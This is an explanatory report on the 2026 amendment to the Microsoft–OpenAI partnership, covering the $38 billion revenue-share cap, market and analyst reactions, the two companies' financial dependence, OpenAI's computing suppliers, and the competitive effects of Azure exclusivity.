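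After OpenAI reaches the cap, it keeps another 20 cents of every dollar of revenue. At the revenue in the fastest-growth column, that would be worth about $51 billion in 2030 alone. Rolfes argues that OpenAI's plan to become profitable in 2030 could not work without the cap, and Palyekar and Singh note that the cap could strengthen OpenAI's case to investors in an IPO. But OpenAI would still need a great deal of outside money to get to 2030. By September 2026, it expected to spend $278 billion more cash than it took in from 2026 to 2030, according to a *Financial Times* report that Sacra cites. That forecast came five months after the amendment, so it presumably already includes the savings from the cap.

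Neither company has announced what happens to the revenue share after 2030. The simplest reading of "through 2030" is that OpenAI owes nothing after that, even if it has paid less than the full $38 billion. Rolfes considers the period after 2030 a major undisclosed risk because the companies will have to negotiate new terms. OpenAI would have little reason to agree to another revenue share unless it wanted something from Microsoft in return, such as cheaper computing. Microsoft's license runs two years past 2030, so Microsoft may be the one that needs a new deal.

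## How did investors and analysts judge the change?

Investors hardly reacted to the April amendment. Microsoft's shares initially fell 1.3 percent on April 27 but finished the day almost unchanged. Analysts at the brokerage Wedbush Securities thought the new terms were good for Microsoft, while those at the Swiss bank UBS thought Microsoft had given up more than it got. Later results don't clearly show which view was right. Azure has grown faster than before the amendment, but Microsoft now gets a larger share of its revenue from OpenAI, and OpenAI has put off the public offering that Wedbush expected in 2026.

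### Share prices on April 27 and 28

The midday prices for April 27 are from *OpenAI breaks off Microsoft exclusivity* (Soni, Sriram and Nellis, 2026). The closing prices are from The Standard's *Microsoft OpenAI change terms of deal so startup can court Amazon* and Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026).

| | April 27 | April 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Fell 1.3% at first; up 0.3% around midday; closed almost unchanged | Slightly lower during the day |
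| Amazon | Down 0.7% around midday; closed down 1.1% | Slightly lower during the day |
| Alphabet, Google's parent | Up 2.3% around midday; closed up 1.8% | Slightly lower during the day |
| Oracle | Closed lower | Down 7.7% before the market opened; down 4.2% by late morning |
| S&P 500 index | Closed up 0.1% | Closed down 0.5% |
| Nasdaq Composite index | Closed up 0.2% | Closed down 0.9% |

Amazon's shares fell and Alphabet's rose on April 27, although the amendment gave both companies the same new chance to sell OpenAI's models. If investors had been reacting to the deal, Amazon should have gained more, because it already had a partnership with OpenAI and its chief executive was promising the models within weeks. Instead, both stocks moved with their sectors. Consumer discretionary stocks, which include Amazon, fell 0.8 percent, and communication services stocks, which include Alphabet,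 rose 0.9 percent, though companies this large account for part of those averages.

Oracle's fall on April 28 had a different cause. The night before, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had missed its own targets for new users and revenue, and that its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, was worried about paying for future computing contracts. Oracle had the most to lose because of its $300 billion contract with OpenAI. SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, closed almost 10 percent lower in Tokyo, according to Reuters' *Oracle, CoreWeave lead AI selloff on OpenAI growth concerns* (2026).

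The amendment doesn't explain Oracle's fall on April 27 very well either. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Is Bullish on Oracle, But Investors Aren’t Buying It* (2026) reports that the stock fell for six straight sessions through April 30, losing 14 percent in total. The streak began on April 23, two trading days before the companies announced the new terms.

### Why a one-day move is weak evidence

News moves a share price only if investors didn't already expect it. Amazon's partnership with OpenAI had been public since February and Microsoft's objections since March, so many investors probably expected some compromise. They also didn't know the most important number, the $38 billion cap, until The Information reported it on May 11.

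Microsoft is so large that even a correct market reaction might have been hard to see. The company was worth a little over $3 trillion in April, so the early 1.3 percent fall in its share price came to about $40 billion. If OpenAI's revenue grows by 50 percent a year, the new payment terms might cost Microsoft $42 billion to $77 billion by the end of 2030, which is at most about 2.5 percent of its market value. The cost would be much smaller if revenue grows more slowly. A stock can easily move 1 or 2 percent in a day for other reasons.

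Other events that week could also have influenced investors. A court seated the jury in Musk's case against OpenAI and Microsoft on the day of the announcement, Roytburg (2026) reported in Fortune. Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet were due to publish results on April 29. Reuters' *S&P 500, Nasdaq, close slightly higher in cautious start* (2026) described muted trading before a week in which companies making up about 44 percent of the S&P 500's value would report. An investor with doubts about the OpenAI deal had good reason to wait two days for Microsoft's results.

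Share prices over a longer period don't isolate the amendment's effect either, because the earnings results then have a much larger effect. Microsoft beat analysts' forecasts on April 29, with revenue of $82.9 billion against an expected $81.5 billion, according to investingLive. Its shares still fell, and they closed April at $407.78, according to the price history *Microsoft (MSFT) in 2026*, about 4 percent below their price on the day of the amendment. Alphabet rose 10 percent on April 30 alone. Microsoft's fall was probably due more to spending than to OpenAI, since Hood had just forecast about $190 billion of capital expenditure for 2026, but share prices alone aren't enough to separate the two effects.

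Investors had already shown that they cared about OpenAI. After reporting results in January, Microsoft lost about $357 billion of market value in one day, its largest one-day loss ever. investingLive attributes the fall to heavy spending, slow adoption of Copilot and worries about the economics of the OpenAI relationship.

### The arguments for and against

Within hours, Wedbush's analysts, including Dan Ives, called the amendment "a net positive for Microsoft". MT Newswires' *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Partnership* (2026) reports their three main reasons: Microsoft "locks in a six-year IP control over OpenAI technology", keeps a large stake in OpenAI, and can now collect all the revenue from sales on its own platform.

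Wedbush gave the amendment too much credit for the license. Microsoft already had rights through 2032 under the October 2025 agreement, and the April amendment weakened those rights by making them non-exclusive. Wedbush's point about revenue is better, because Microsoft now keeps everything an Azure customer pays for an OpenAI model. But that customer can also buy the model from Amazon, and the payments Microsoft no longer has to make totaled only about $300 million in 2025.

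UBS gave the opposite verdict the next day. It listed the loss of API exclusivity and the switch to a non-exclusive license as concessions by Microsoft, according to MT Newswires' *Microsoft Appears to Have Made More Concessions Than Gains Under Amended Deal* (2026). Some companies that came to Azure for OpenAI's models presumably then bought databases, storage and other services there.

One reply to UBS is that Azure did not depend on OpenAI's models alone. An article by the financial site Barchart argued that Microsoft had enough scale and large business customers to keep making money from AI without exclusivity. Microsoft was also turning customers away for lack of capacity. Hood said on April 29 that demand for Azure "continues to exceed available capacity". If one customer left for AWS, Microsoft could therefore probably give the machines to another. That makes the loss less serious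 until Microsoft has machines to spare.

Analysts at the British bank Barclays saw the shortage as a reason to welcome the deal. They wrote that Microsoft no longer had to build every data center OpenAI needed, which would free money for Copilot and other cloud customers. But since October, only OpenAI's API had been tied to Azure, so the April change could free little beyond the resources needed for the API. Two days later, Microsoft forecast $190 billion in spending, which did not suggest that it planned to build less.

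Some analysts also thought Microsoft would now depend less on one customer. investingLive wrote that the amendment removed a risk that had led analysts to question the quality of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of orders. This seems doubtful, because OpenAI accounted for about 45 percent of that backlog, and nothing in the announcement reduced what OpenAI had promised to buy or made it better able to pay. Friar's reported worries, which came out the night after the amendment, were about those same contracts. The amendment did remove the risk that an AGI finding would end OpenAI's revenue-share payments early, but those payments are separate from the cloud orders.

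The other main objection was to the cap, which limited what Microsoft would earn if OpenAI did well. Wedbush accepted this point after the size of the cap became known, but still considered the deal good for Microsoft. It wrote that OpenAI would pay more in the near term because it had given up an option to defer some payments to 2032, according to MT Newswires' *Microsoft's Revised OpenAI Deal Strengthens AI Strategy* (2026). The companies haven't confirmed that OpenAI gave up this option. If it did, that answers a question they left open in April and may explain why Sacra gave 2032 as the end date for the payments.

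Getting the money sooner would make up for only part of what Microsoft could lose. If OpenAI could have delayed half of the $38 billion by three years, receiving that half on time would be worth about $4 billion to Microsoft at an 8 percent interest rate. If OpenAI's revenue grew 25 percent a year from $50 billion in 2027, the new payment terms would cost Microsoft $12 billion to $33 billion, even after subtracting the payments it no longer makes to OpenAI. Wedbush's case therefore depends mainly on Microsoft's stake in OpenAI and the value of greater certainty.

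The change led few analysts to revise their ratings. UBS kept its "buy" rating and a price target of $510, according to *UBS reiterates Microsoft stock Buy rating despite OpenAI concessions*. Barchart counted 49 analysts covering Microsoft, with a consensus rating of "strong buy". Such uniform ratings are weak evidence of what analysts thought of one contract. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, whose analysts cover Microsoft, also had business at stake because they were leading OpenAI's planned IPO, according to Rolfes.

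### One question on the earnings call

Seven analysts asked questions on Microsoft's April 29 earnings call, but only Kirk Materne of the investment bank Evercore asked about the new agreement. He asked Hood whether anything in it should change analysts' financial forecasts compared with "a couple weeks ago". He also asked Nadella what else analysts should take from it, and suggested that it was a chance for Microsoft to use a wider range of models.

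Nadella answered first, saying he always focused on "ensuring that there's a win-win construct at all times" in a partnership because that was how companies remained good partners. He said this one gave Microsoft the license, a large cloud customer and a stake in OpenAI. He added that the partnership had evolved because customers had come to expect a choice of models.

Hood told analysts that OpenAI's revenue share would continue through 2030 and said "the predictability of that is a real positive for us". She also noted that the license was now royalty-free.

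Microsoft's transcript shows that neither executive mentioned the cap or the loss of exclusivity in answering Materne. Hood gave no figures, so analysts still couldn't work out how much to change their forecasts. Her point about predictability is partly fair, since an AGI finding can no longer cut off the payments. But the cap also makes income more predictable by limiting how much Microsoft can receive.

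Both had an interest in presenting the deal well, because they run the company that agreed to it and were speaking to people whose recommendations affect its share price. Everything they listed was a real benefit, but Nadella called the deal a "win-win" while naming only benefits to Microsoft. All three existed before April.

### Amazon's gain and OpenAI's public offering

UBS called the change a major win for Amazon. For three years, cloud customers who wanted OpenAI's latest models had gone to Microsoft instead of Amazon, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon to Sell OpenAI Tech After Microsoft Cedes Exclusivity* (2026). Garman, the head of AWS, told Bloomberg Television that customers had asked for the models "for a really long time". He was about to start selling them, so his remark was partly a sales pitch, but Dresser had made the same point in a memo to OpenAI's staff.

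Amazon's shares still fell that day. Investors may have already priced in the benefit, since the February partnership was public and most analysts were enthusiastic about Amazon before the amendment. Barchart's *Amazon Reports Earnings Tomorrow* counted 55 "buy" recommendations among 58 analysts. The UBS analyst Stephen Ju expected AWS to grow by 38 percent in 2026, compared with an average forecast of 26 percent. AWS also had other reasons to grow, including Anthropic's promise to spend $100 billion with it over ten years.

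Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, thought the deal mattered at least as much to OpenAI. He called it "essential for OpenAI to be successful in the enterprise market" and expected AWS and Google Cloud customers to start considering OpenAI alongside Anthropic. OpenAI had been losing market share among businesses. Rolfes estimates that Anthropic had 40 percent of businesses' spending on large language models in the first quarter of 2026 and OpenAI had 27 percent, after OpenAI had led 18 months earlier. Exclusivity kept OpenAI off the cloud services where many businesses were already buying Claude, but it can't be the whole reason for the loss, because businesses could always buy from OpenAI directly.

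Wedbush wrote on April 27 that the amendment put OpenAI on "a strong path forward to going public" by removing barriers in its original partnership with Microsoft. A day later, after the report of missed targets, Wedbush called worries about OpenAI overblown and still expected an IPO by the end of the year, according to MT Newswires' *Oracle Set to Outperform Despite OpenAI Concerns Weighing on Tech Sector* (2026). Reuters reported that the offering could value OpenAI at up to $1 trillion.

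Rolfes was more skeptical. He agreed that the cap was "the most important pre-IPO financial event", but calculated that OpenAI's $852 billion valuation at the time made sense only if it produced about $95 billion to $105 billion of free cash flow (the money left after running costs and investment) in 2030. Extrapolating from the first quarter of 2026, he put OpenAI's 2030 revenue at only $90 billion to $120 billion. Once OpenAI reaches the cap, it would save 20 percent of revenue, or $18 billion to $24 billion a year. That would supply about a fifth of the cash that investors were counting on, and OpenAI would have to find the rest through faster growth or lower costs.

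### Which predictions held?

| Prediction | Who made it | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI goes public by the end of 2026 | Wedbush | It filed confidentially in June, then delayed the IPO to the first half of 2027 |
| AWS and Google Cloud customers consider OpenAI's models | Luria | Sales on AWS are growing, though OpenAI gives no figures; Google was apparently still limiting access in late November |
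| Azure's growth speeds up modestly in the second half of 2026 | Hood | Growth rose from 40 percent in the first quarter of 2026 to 48 percent in the third |
| Microsoft relies less on OpenAI | Wedbush | OpenAI's part of Microsoft's revenue has risen |
| Microsoft can spend less on data centers for OpenAI | Barclays | Unclear: quarterly capital spending rose from $31.9 billion to $45.2 billion, but was below Microsoft's forecast |

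UBS's main worry has not come true so far. Azure brought in $33.2 billion in the quarter to September, according to *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026), and *Microsoft опубликовала квартальный отчёт* (ServerNews, 2026) reported that Microsoft's shares rose about 4 percent in after-hours trading. By then, investors were worried more about the cost of AI than about the loss of exclusive rights, as the headline of *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears* (Irish Times, 2026) shows.

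But this was an easy test for Microsoft. By the end of September, AWS had been selling OpenAI's models for production use for only four months, and Google hadn't started. If Azure was still short of capacity, as Hood had expected, Microsoft could have lost customers to AWS without losing revenue. OpenAI is also one of Azure's largest customers. Azure's quarterly revenue was about $10.8 billion higher than a year earlier, and all of OpenAI's business with Microsoft came to about $10 billion in the same quarter. OpenAI could account for a good part of Azure's growth, but not all of it, because some of the $10 billion was revenue share and OpenAI was already spending heavily a year earlier.

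The prediction that Microsoft would rely less on OpenAI has proved the least accurate. After the July results, CRN reported that Nadella was telling customers to treat AI models as "an input" to their own business, which fits the optimists' view that Microsoft can sell whichever model a customer wants. A week later, Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, described an analysis of Microsoft's filings that suggested the company still relied heavily on OpenAI. Bishop (2026) reported in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that by October, OpenAI brought Microsoft more quarterly revenue than either Xbox or search and advertising.

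Microsoft's share price has recovered since April, but analysts' average target for it has hardly changed. When the companies announced the amendment, the average target was $571.95 and the shares traded at about $423. By the autumn, Google's summary of analyst ratings showed an average target of $573.17 and a price of about $509, with 34 of 35 analysts recommending the stock. Microsoft reported two more sets of results in that time, so the roughly 20 percent rise in its share price is weak evidence of whether investors came to like the new contract.

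## Have the two companies become less dependent on each other?

OpenAI depends on Microsoft much less than it did, mainly because it can now get computing power from several other companies. Microsoft, however, gets a growing share of its revenue from OpenAI. Microsoft uses more models from other developers than before, but still relies heavily on OpenAI's. It also owns a smaller percentage of OpenAI than it once did, though the stake is worth more.

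### What OpenAI pays Microsoft

In its annual report, Microsoft reported $24.1 billion in "revenue from commercial arrangements with OpenAI, inclusive of revenue-sharing payments" for the year to June 2026. It had never published this figure before, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI business is booming*. Microsoft explained that accounting rules treat OpenAI as a related party because of the kind of stake Microsoft holds. But it had held such a stake for years, so this doesn't explain the timing. Olga Usvyatsky, an accounting researcher, suggested that the disclosure might be related to OpenAI's plans to go public.

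The payments have kept growing. Bishop, citing Microsoft's next quarterly filing, reported $10 billion of revenue from OpenAI for July to September 2026. That was more than Microsoft made from Windows PC licensing and Surface devices.

| Period | Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI | Part of Microsoft's total revenue |
|---|---|---|
| January–December 2025 | About $17.2 billion | 5.6% |
| July 2025–June 2026 | $24.1 billion | 7.3% |
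| July–September 2026 | About $10 billion | 10.8% |

The first row uses expenses from OpenAI's accounts, which may not match Microsoft's books exactly. Still, OpenAI's share of Microsoft's revenue has nearly doubled since 2025. Microsoft wrote in its annual report that no single customer accounted for more than 10 percent of its revenue. It won't be able to write that about the current fiscal year if OpenAI's share stays near 11 percent.

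OpenAI also explains much of Microsoft's growth. Microsoft's total revenue for the September quarter was $92.3 billion, up from $77.7 billion a year earlier, according to its *FY27 Q1* results. OpenAI had been paying Microsoft an average of $4.3 billion a quarter in 2025, so it probably accounted for almost 40 percent of the increase.

OpenAI's sales allow a rough estimate of how the $24.1 billion was split between revenue share and payment for services. OpenAI took in about $21 billion over the same 12 months, so at 20 percent it would have owed Microsoft about $4 billion in revenue share. The remaining $20 billion or so was probably almost all for computing.

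The split matters because the revenue share costs Microsoft almost nothing to collect but will stop at the cap or at the end of 2030. To sell computing, Microsoft must first build data centers and buy chips, but OpenAI will need computing for as long as it exists. Jackson Ader, an analyst at KeyBanc, told reporters he would look at the $24.1 billion "more favorably" the more of it came from services to OpenAI. If the estimate above is right, more than 80 percent of it came from those services.

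Neither figure includes what Microsoft earns by selling OpenAI's technology to other customers. When the insurance company from the earlier example subscribes to Copilot or uses GPT-6 Astra on Azure, Microsoft counts the money as revenue from the insurer. The disclosures therefore show how much Microsoft depends on OpenAI as a customer, but not as a supplier.

OpenAI owed Microsoft $6.0 billion on June 30, 2026, but that alone isn't a sign that it was struggling to pay. The debt equaled three months of payments at the year's average pace, and Microsoft normally expects customers to pay within 30 to 60 days. However, OpenAI's purchases were rising, so its purchases in the June quarter were probably well above average and the debt closer to two months' worth. Some of the debt may also have been deferred revenue share.

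### Does OpenAI supply 70 percent of Microsoft's AI revenue?

After Microsoft published the $24.1 billion figure, Bloomberg estimated that OpenAI had accounted for "more than half, and likely about 70%" of Microsoft's AI sales for the year. Bloomberg had to estimate Microsoft's total AI sales because the company doesn't regularly report them.

Bloomberg started from Microsoft's April announcement that its AI business had passed an annual revenue run rate of $37 billion (Neowin, *Microsoft Q3 2026 Earnings*, 2026). A run rate annualizes recent revenue, so it overstates what a growing business has earned over the past 12 months. Bloomberg therefore assumed that the run rate kept growing at 123 percent a year, the pace Microsoft had reported for March, and calculated AI revenue of roughly $34 billion for the year to June (quoted in Zitron, *Microsoft Disclosures Suggest OpenAI Sales Account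 For Around 70% Of FY26 AI*, 2026). OpenAI's $24.1 billion is 71 percent of that.

The growth assumption doesn't affect the answer much. The $37 billion run rate dates from the March quarter, the third of Microsoft's fiscal year. If growth was slower than Bloomberg assumed, sales were lower after that point but higher before it. If the run rate describes the middle of the quarter, halving the growth rate raises the year's total only to about $35 billion, and OpenAI's share of it is still close to 70 percent.

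A more serious uncertainty is what Microsoft counts as its AI business. Bloomberg's method assumes that everything OpenAI pays belongs in the total. If Microsoft leaves out the revenue share, OpenAI's part falls to about $20 billion of $34 billion, or 59 percent. It would fall further if Microsoft also left out OpenAI's spending on ordinary storage and networking. "More than half" is therefore a safe reading, and 70 percent is a reasonable guess.

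Zitron, a longtime critic of the AI industry, thinks the true figure could be much higher than 70 percent, and argues that Microsoft has gained little from its AI spending except one very large customer. He points to the $261.3 billion Microsoft has spent on capital projects since the start of 2022, but much of that money went into data centers that also serve ordinary cloud customers. Microsoft's server products and cloud services brought in $129.4 billion in the year to June, and only about 15 percent of that came from OpenAI's computing.

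The same concentration exists at Microsoft's rivals. Zitron cites analysts' estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together supply more than 70 percent of AI revenue across Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Microsoft could therefore rely less on OpenAI by selling more to Anthropic, yet still depend on very few AI companies, which spend more than they earn.

### The $250 billion Azure commitment

In October 2025, OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft includes this in its remaining performance obligation, the amount customers have contracted to pay for services it hasn't yet delivered. For business customers, that amount was $392 billion at the end of September 2025, according to VectorShift, and $625 billion three months later. The $233 billion increase suggests that Microsoft treated nearly the whole commitment as a firm order.

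At the end of 2025, OpenAI accounted for about $280 billion of the total, or 45 percent, which implies it had around $30 billion of earlier orders outstanding. The total has since grown to $677 billion. If OpenAI has placed no large new orders, its share has probably fallen to a little under 40 percent, because it has used some of what it ordered and other customers have signed contracts.

The companies haven't announced how long OpenAI has to spend the $250 billion. OpenAI probably bought about $8 billion of computing from Microsoft in the September 2026 quarter. At that pace, spending the full amount would take almost eight years.

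OpenAI will owe the $250 billion only as Microsoft delivers the computing, and Microsoft will be paid in full only if OpenAI has the money. OpenAI expects to spend far more than it earns through 2030, so it will need more money from investors. Microsoft is no longer one of the main ones. It had paid in $11.6 billion of its promised $13 billion by September 2025, according to a filing quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter* (2025). By June 2026 the total was $11.9 billion, so Microsoft gave OpenAI only about $300 million during nine months in which OpenAI paid it many billions. The rest of what OpenAI paid Microsoft came from OpenAI's customers and other investors, including Amazon.

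### What if OpenAI can't pay?

If OpenAI ran out of money, Microsoft would lose in several ways, and most of the loss wouldn't appear in its accounts at once.

| What Microsoft has at stake | Amount | If OpenAI stopped paying |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's unpaid bills | $6.0 billion on June 30, 2026 | Microsoft would lose whatever it couldn't collect |
| Recorded value of its OpenAI shares | At most $12.0 billion on June 30, 2026 | Microsoft might have to reduce this to zero |
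| Azure services that OpenAI has ordered but not yet received | About $280 billion at the end of 2025 | Microsoft would lose future sales, with no immediate loss to record |
| Leases that haven't started yet, mainly for data centers | $329.1 billion on June 30, 2026, for all customers | Microsoft would still owe the rent on any lease it couldn't cancel |

The leases are the most worrying item, even though only some are for OpenAI's use. They start between Microsoft's 2027 and 2033 fiscal years and run for up to 20 years, and some depend on contractual conditions. If OpenAI did not use the space meant for it, Microsoft would have to find other customers.

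Microsoft could fairly easily find other customers for the machines OpenAI uses while Azure is turning customers away for lack of capacity. That could be much harder if OpenAI stopped paying because investors had lost confidence in AI and cut off its funding. They would probably also stop funding other AI companies, which are the customers most likely to want the same machines.

Renegotiation is more likely than a complete failure to pay. OpenAI and Microsoft have already rewritten their contract twice since October 2025, and pushing OpenAI into bankruptcy would reduce the value of Microsoft's own stake in the company. In its annual report, Microsoft warns in general terms that partners may delay or reduce their purchases. It also says that estimating its remaining performance obligation involves judgments about "potential renegotiation of commitments".

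Outsiders might not notice if the companies renegotiated OpenAI's order. If Microsoft let OpenAI spread the same $250 billion over 12 years instead of eight, Microsoft's total order backlog would stay the same. Only the part Microsoft expects to earn in the next 12 months would fall, and it reports that part for all customers together, at about 30 percent of the total. A cut to the order would be easier to notice, since a reduction of $125 billion would lower the backlog by about 18 percent.

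It is also unclear what OpenAI's contract allows it to do without Microsoft's agreement. It may have to pay for computing it doesn't use, or it may be able to delay or cancel some of the order for a fee.

### How much of OpenAI does Microsoft own?

Microsoft owned about 25 percent of OpenAI on June 30, 2026, according to its annual report. Many articles still give the older figure of 27 percent, from the October 2025 announcement. That figure was still correct at the end of March 2026, when Microsoft held "approximately 27 percent of OpenAI on an as-converted basis", according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026). "As-converted" means that securities that can turn into ordinary shares are counted as if they had already done so.

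The percentage fell because OpenAI sold new shares to Amazon and other investors, not because Microsoft sold any of its own.

Some accounts put Microsoft's stake in OpenAI at about 23 percent, which is probably closer to the current figure. OpenAI's 2026 funding round raised its valuation from $730 billion to $852 billion. If Microsoft bought no new shares, its stake would have fallen from 27 percent to about 23 percent once all the investors had paid. Amazon paid $21.3 billion of its investment after June, so Microsoft's June figure wouldn't have shown the full reduction.

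Microsoft's stake in OpenAI can make its reported profit misleading. Microsoft calculates what it would receive if OpenAI distributed its net assets at the values in OpenAI's books, and reports the change in that amount as a gain or loss. It doesn't record the shares at their market price. When OpenAI loses money, its net assets shrink and Microsoft usually records a loss.

New investors can have the opposite effect. For example, Microsoft might own 40 percent of a company with $10 billion of net assets, a share of $4 billion. If other investors then pay the company $30 billion for a quarter of it, Microsoft's stake falls to 30 percent, but the company now has $40 billion, so Microsoft's share is worth $12 billion. Microsoft records an $8 billion gain, which accountants call a dilution gain, without having sold anything or received any cash.

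| Period | Effect of the OpenAI stake on Microsoft's net income |
|---|---|
| Year to June 2025 | Reduced it by $3.6 billion |
| July–September 2025 | Reduced it by $3.1 billion |
| October–December 2025 | Increased it by about $7.6 billion |
| January–March 2026 | Reduced it by $14 million |
| April–June 2026 | Increased it by about $0.5 billion |
| July–September 2026 | Increased it by $0.2 billion |

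The jump at the end of 2025 came mainly from OpenAI's conversion into a public benefit corporation. Microsoft (2026) reported net income of $38.5 billion for that quarter, but $30.9 billion without the effect of OpenAI.

OpenAI was still losing billions of dollars in 2026, yet its effect on Microsoft's profit was close to zero. The most likely reason is that money from new investors offset the losses in Microsoft's calculation. Microsoft's profit is therefore a poor guide to how OpenAI is doing. Windows Central cites an estimate that OpenAI lost $11.5 billion in the September 2025 quarter, which seems to come from dividing Microsoft's $3.1 billion loss on OpenAI by its 27 percent stake. The estimate is rough because the $3.1 billion is after tax and Microsoft's accounting doesn't follow its ownership percentage.

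Microsoft also publishes an adjusted profit that leaves out gains and losses on its stake in OpenAI. This can make Microsoft look more independent of OpenAI than it is, because the adjusted figure still includes any profit Microsoft made from the $24.1 billion that OpenAI paid it.

At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, a 23 percent stake is worth about $196 billion. Microsoft's larger stake in October 2025 was worth $135 billion. The $196 billion is around 5 percent of Microsoft's market value in autumn 2026, so a collapse in OpenAI's value would hurt Microsoft's shareholders, but they could absorb the loss.

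OpenAI hardly needs Microsoft as an investor any more. By June, Microsoft had only $1.1 billion of its commitment left to pay, and Amazon alone has invested almost four times Microsoft's whole commitment.

### Where does OpenAI get its computing power?

Until January 2025, OpenAI had to get all its computing from Microsoft. Since then it has signed very large contracts with other suppliers. CoreWeave, in the table below, specializes in renting out AI chips.

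| Supplier | When OpenAI made its commitments | Total | Part of the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | By September 2025 | $300 billion | 41% |
| Microsoft | Mostly October 2025 | About $280 billion | 38% |
| AWS | November 2025 and February 2026 | $138 billion | 19% |
| CoreWeave | March to September 2025 | About $22 billion | 3% |

OpenAI also rents computing from Google, though neither company has published the size of that contract. The four totals add up to about $740 billion. That is more than the $665 billion of computing commitments through 2030 that OpenAI described to investors in March 2026, probably because some of the contracts run past 2030.

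These promises of future spending make OpenAI look more independent than it is today. Many of the data centers that Oracle and Amazon plan to use for OpenAI don't exist yet. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft has published what share of OpenAI's computing runs on Azure.

Microsoft probably still provided most of OpenAI's computing in 2025. According to OpenAI's accounts, it spent about $34 billion that year, of which $17.2 billion went to Microsoft. The other half had to cover salaries, marketing and everything else, as well as any computing from other suppliers. Microsoft's share has probably fallen since, but OpenAI's computing purchases from it rose to about $8 billion in the September 2026 quarter, roughly twice the quarterly average for 2025.

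OpenAI therefore couldn't leave Azure quickly. It would have to replace more than $30 billion a year of computing while every large cloud provider is short of capacity. But it no longer has to wait for Microsoft when it needs more, as it did after the launch of ChatGPT. It can order from Oracle or Amazon and use their prices to bargain with Microsoft. If its suppliers build what they have promised, Microsoft may well provide less than half of OpenAI's computing by the end of the decade.

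### Does Microsoft still need OpenAI's models?

Microsoft has far more models to choose from than it did when the partnership began. It offers its cloud customers more than 11,000, according to The Next Web, and has committed $5 billion to Anthropic. GitHub Copilot, its programming assistant, has over 50 million users and lets them pick models from Anthropic, Google, xAI and the Chinese company Moonshot, as well as OpenAI and Microsoft.

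Having other models to choose from hasn't necessarily led Microsoft to use OpenAI's less. In the summer of 2026, Jay Parikh, who runs Microsoft's CoreAI engineering group, told staff to use OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by default in GitHub Copilot. He wrote that moving more work to OpenAI's models would give Microsoft "greater value from our token investment".

Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology is royalty-free. The April amendment ended Microsoft's payments to OpenAI, which may have given Microsoft more reason to use that technology, even though the amendment loosened the partnership in other ways.

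One memo about employees' programming tools is limited evidence, though. Around the same time, Microsoft was replacing large models in Excel and PowerPoint with its own small ones. It seems to be using its own models where a small one is good enough and OpenAI's where it needs a stronger one.

OpenAI needs very little of Microsoft's technology. AWS already runs OpenAI's models on its own Bedrock system, so they can work without Azure. Microsoft would have a harder time without OpenAI. If OpenAI stopped supplying new models, Microsoft could use its own for routine office work, but for the hardest tasks it would probably have to pay a competitor such as Anthropic until its models caught up.

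## Did the exclusivity harm competition, and does ending it help?

The exclusivity probably did some harm to competition, because it gave cloud customers a reason to choose Azure that was unrelated to its quality or price. But without it, Microsoft might not have paid for OpenAI's first supercomputers. No authority is known to have found the exclusivity illegal, and a US judge has dismissed an antitrust claim over it. Customers have had more places to buy OpenAI's models since April 2026, though AWS initially charged the same prices as OpenAI.

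### How an exclusive contract can harm customers

Suppose the insurance company from the earlier example can get storage and databases from AWS for $1 million a year, or the same services from Azure for $1.2 million. It values OpenAI's best model at $300,000 a year more than the best alternative on AWS. If only Azure sells OpenAI's model, the insurer moves to Azure, because the better model is worth more to it than the extra $200,000. If AWS sells the model too, the insurer stays with AWS and saves the $200,000. Under exclusivity, Azure wins the storage and database business despite charging more, so it has less reason to lower its price.

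The insurer could also keep its records on AWS and send them to Azure only when it needed the model. That limits the harm, but the insurer has to review a second supplier's security and move data between the two clouds.

An exclusive contract does less harm when customers have good alternatives. If Claude on AWS were nearly as good as OpenAI's model, the insurer might value OpenAI's model at only $50,000 more than Claude, and would stay on AWS. The harm was therefore probably greatest in 2023, when OpenAI had few close competitors. Rolfes estimated that by early 2026, businesses were spending more on Anthropic's models than on OpenAI's.

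Exclusivity can also harm the company that accepts it. Until January 2025, OpenAI had to get all its computing from Microsoft, which sold a competing chatbot. Microsoft could have overcharged OpenAI or given it too little computing capacity, and OpenAI's customers would have faced higher prices or slower service.

### Would Microsoft have invested without it?

The usual defense of exclusivity is that nobody would make a risky investment if competitors could share the reward. For example, a $1 billion project might have a one-in-four chance of success. If it works, the investor gets $6 billion as the only seller, or $3 billion if competitors can sell the product too. The average return is $1.5 billion with exclusivity and $750 million without it, so without exclusivity the investor wouldn't go ahead and customers wouldn't get the product at all.

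Microsoft was in a somewhat similar position in 2019. OpenAI had nothing to sell, and Nadella later testified that the return could have been zero. But this argument supports exclusivity only for as long as it takes to make the investment worthwhile. By October 2025, Microsoft's stake alone was worth roughly ten times what it had agreed to invest.

OpenAI and Microsoft ended the exclusivity themselves, so the decision does not raise the concern about investment that a regulator's order would have. If authorities canceled exclusive rights whenever a risky investment paid off, the next investor would ask for better terms or stay away.

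### Anthropic sold through several clouds

Anthropic raised billions of dollars from cloud companies without giving any of them the exclusive right to sell its models. By January 2025, Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion, according to *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report by the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Anthropic's Claude models.

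In late November 2026, customers could use Claude in production on all three major clouds, but they could apparently use OpenAI's models only on Azure and AWS.

Anthropic's experience shows that cloud companies will invest heavily without exclusive sales rights. It is weak evidence about whether Microsoft would have done so in 2019, because the investments in Anthropic came after ChatGPT had shown that people would pay for this technology. It is more relevant to Microsoft's January 2023 deal, made two months after ChatGPT's release, when Microsoft still required OpenAI to host everything on Azure. The comparison is still imperfect, because Microsoft was investing $10 billion at once, more than Amazon had invested in Anthropic by 2025.

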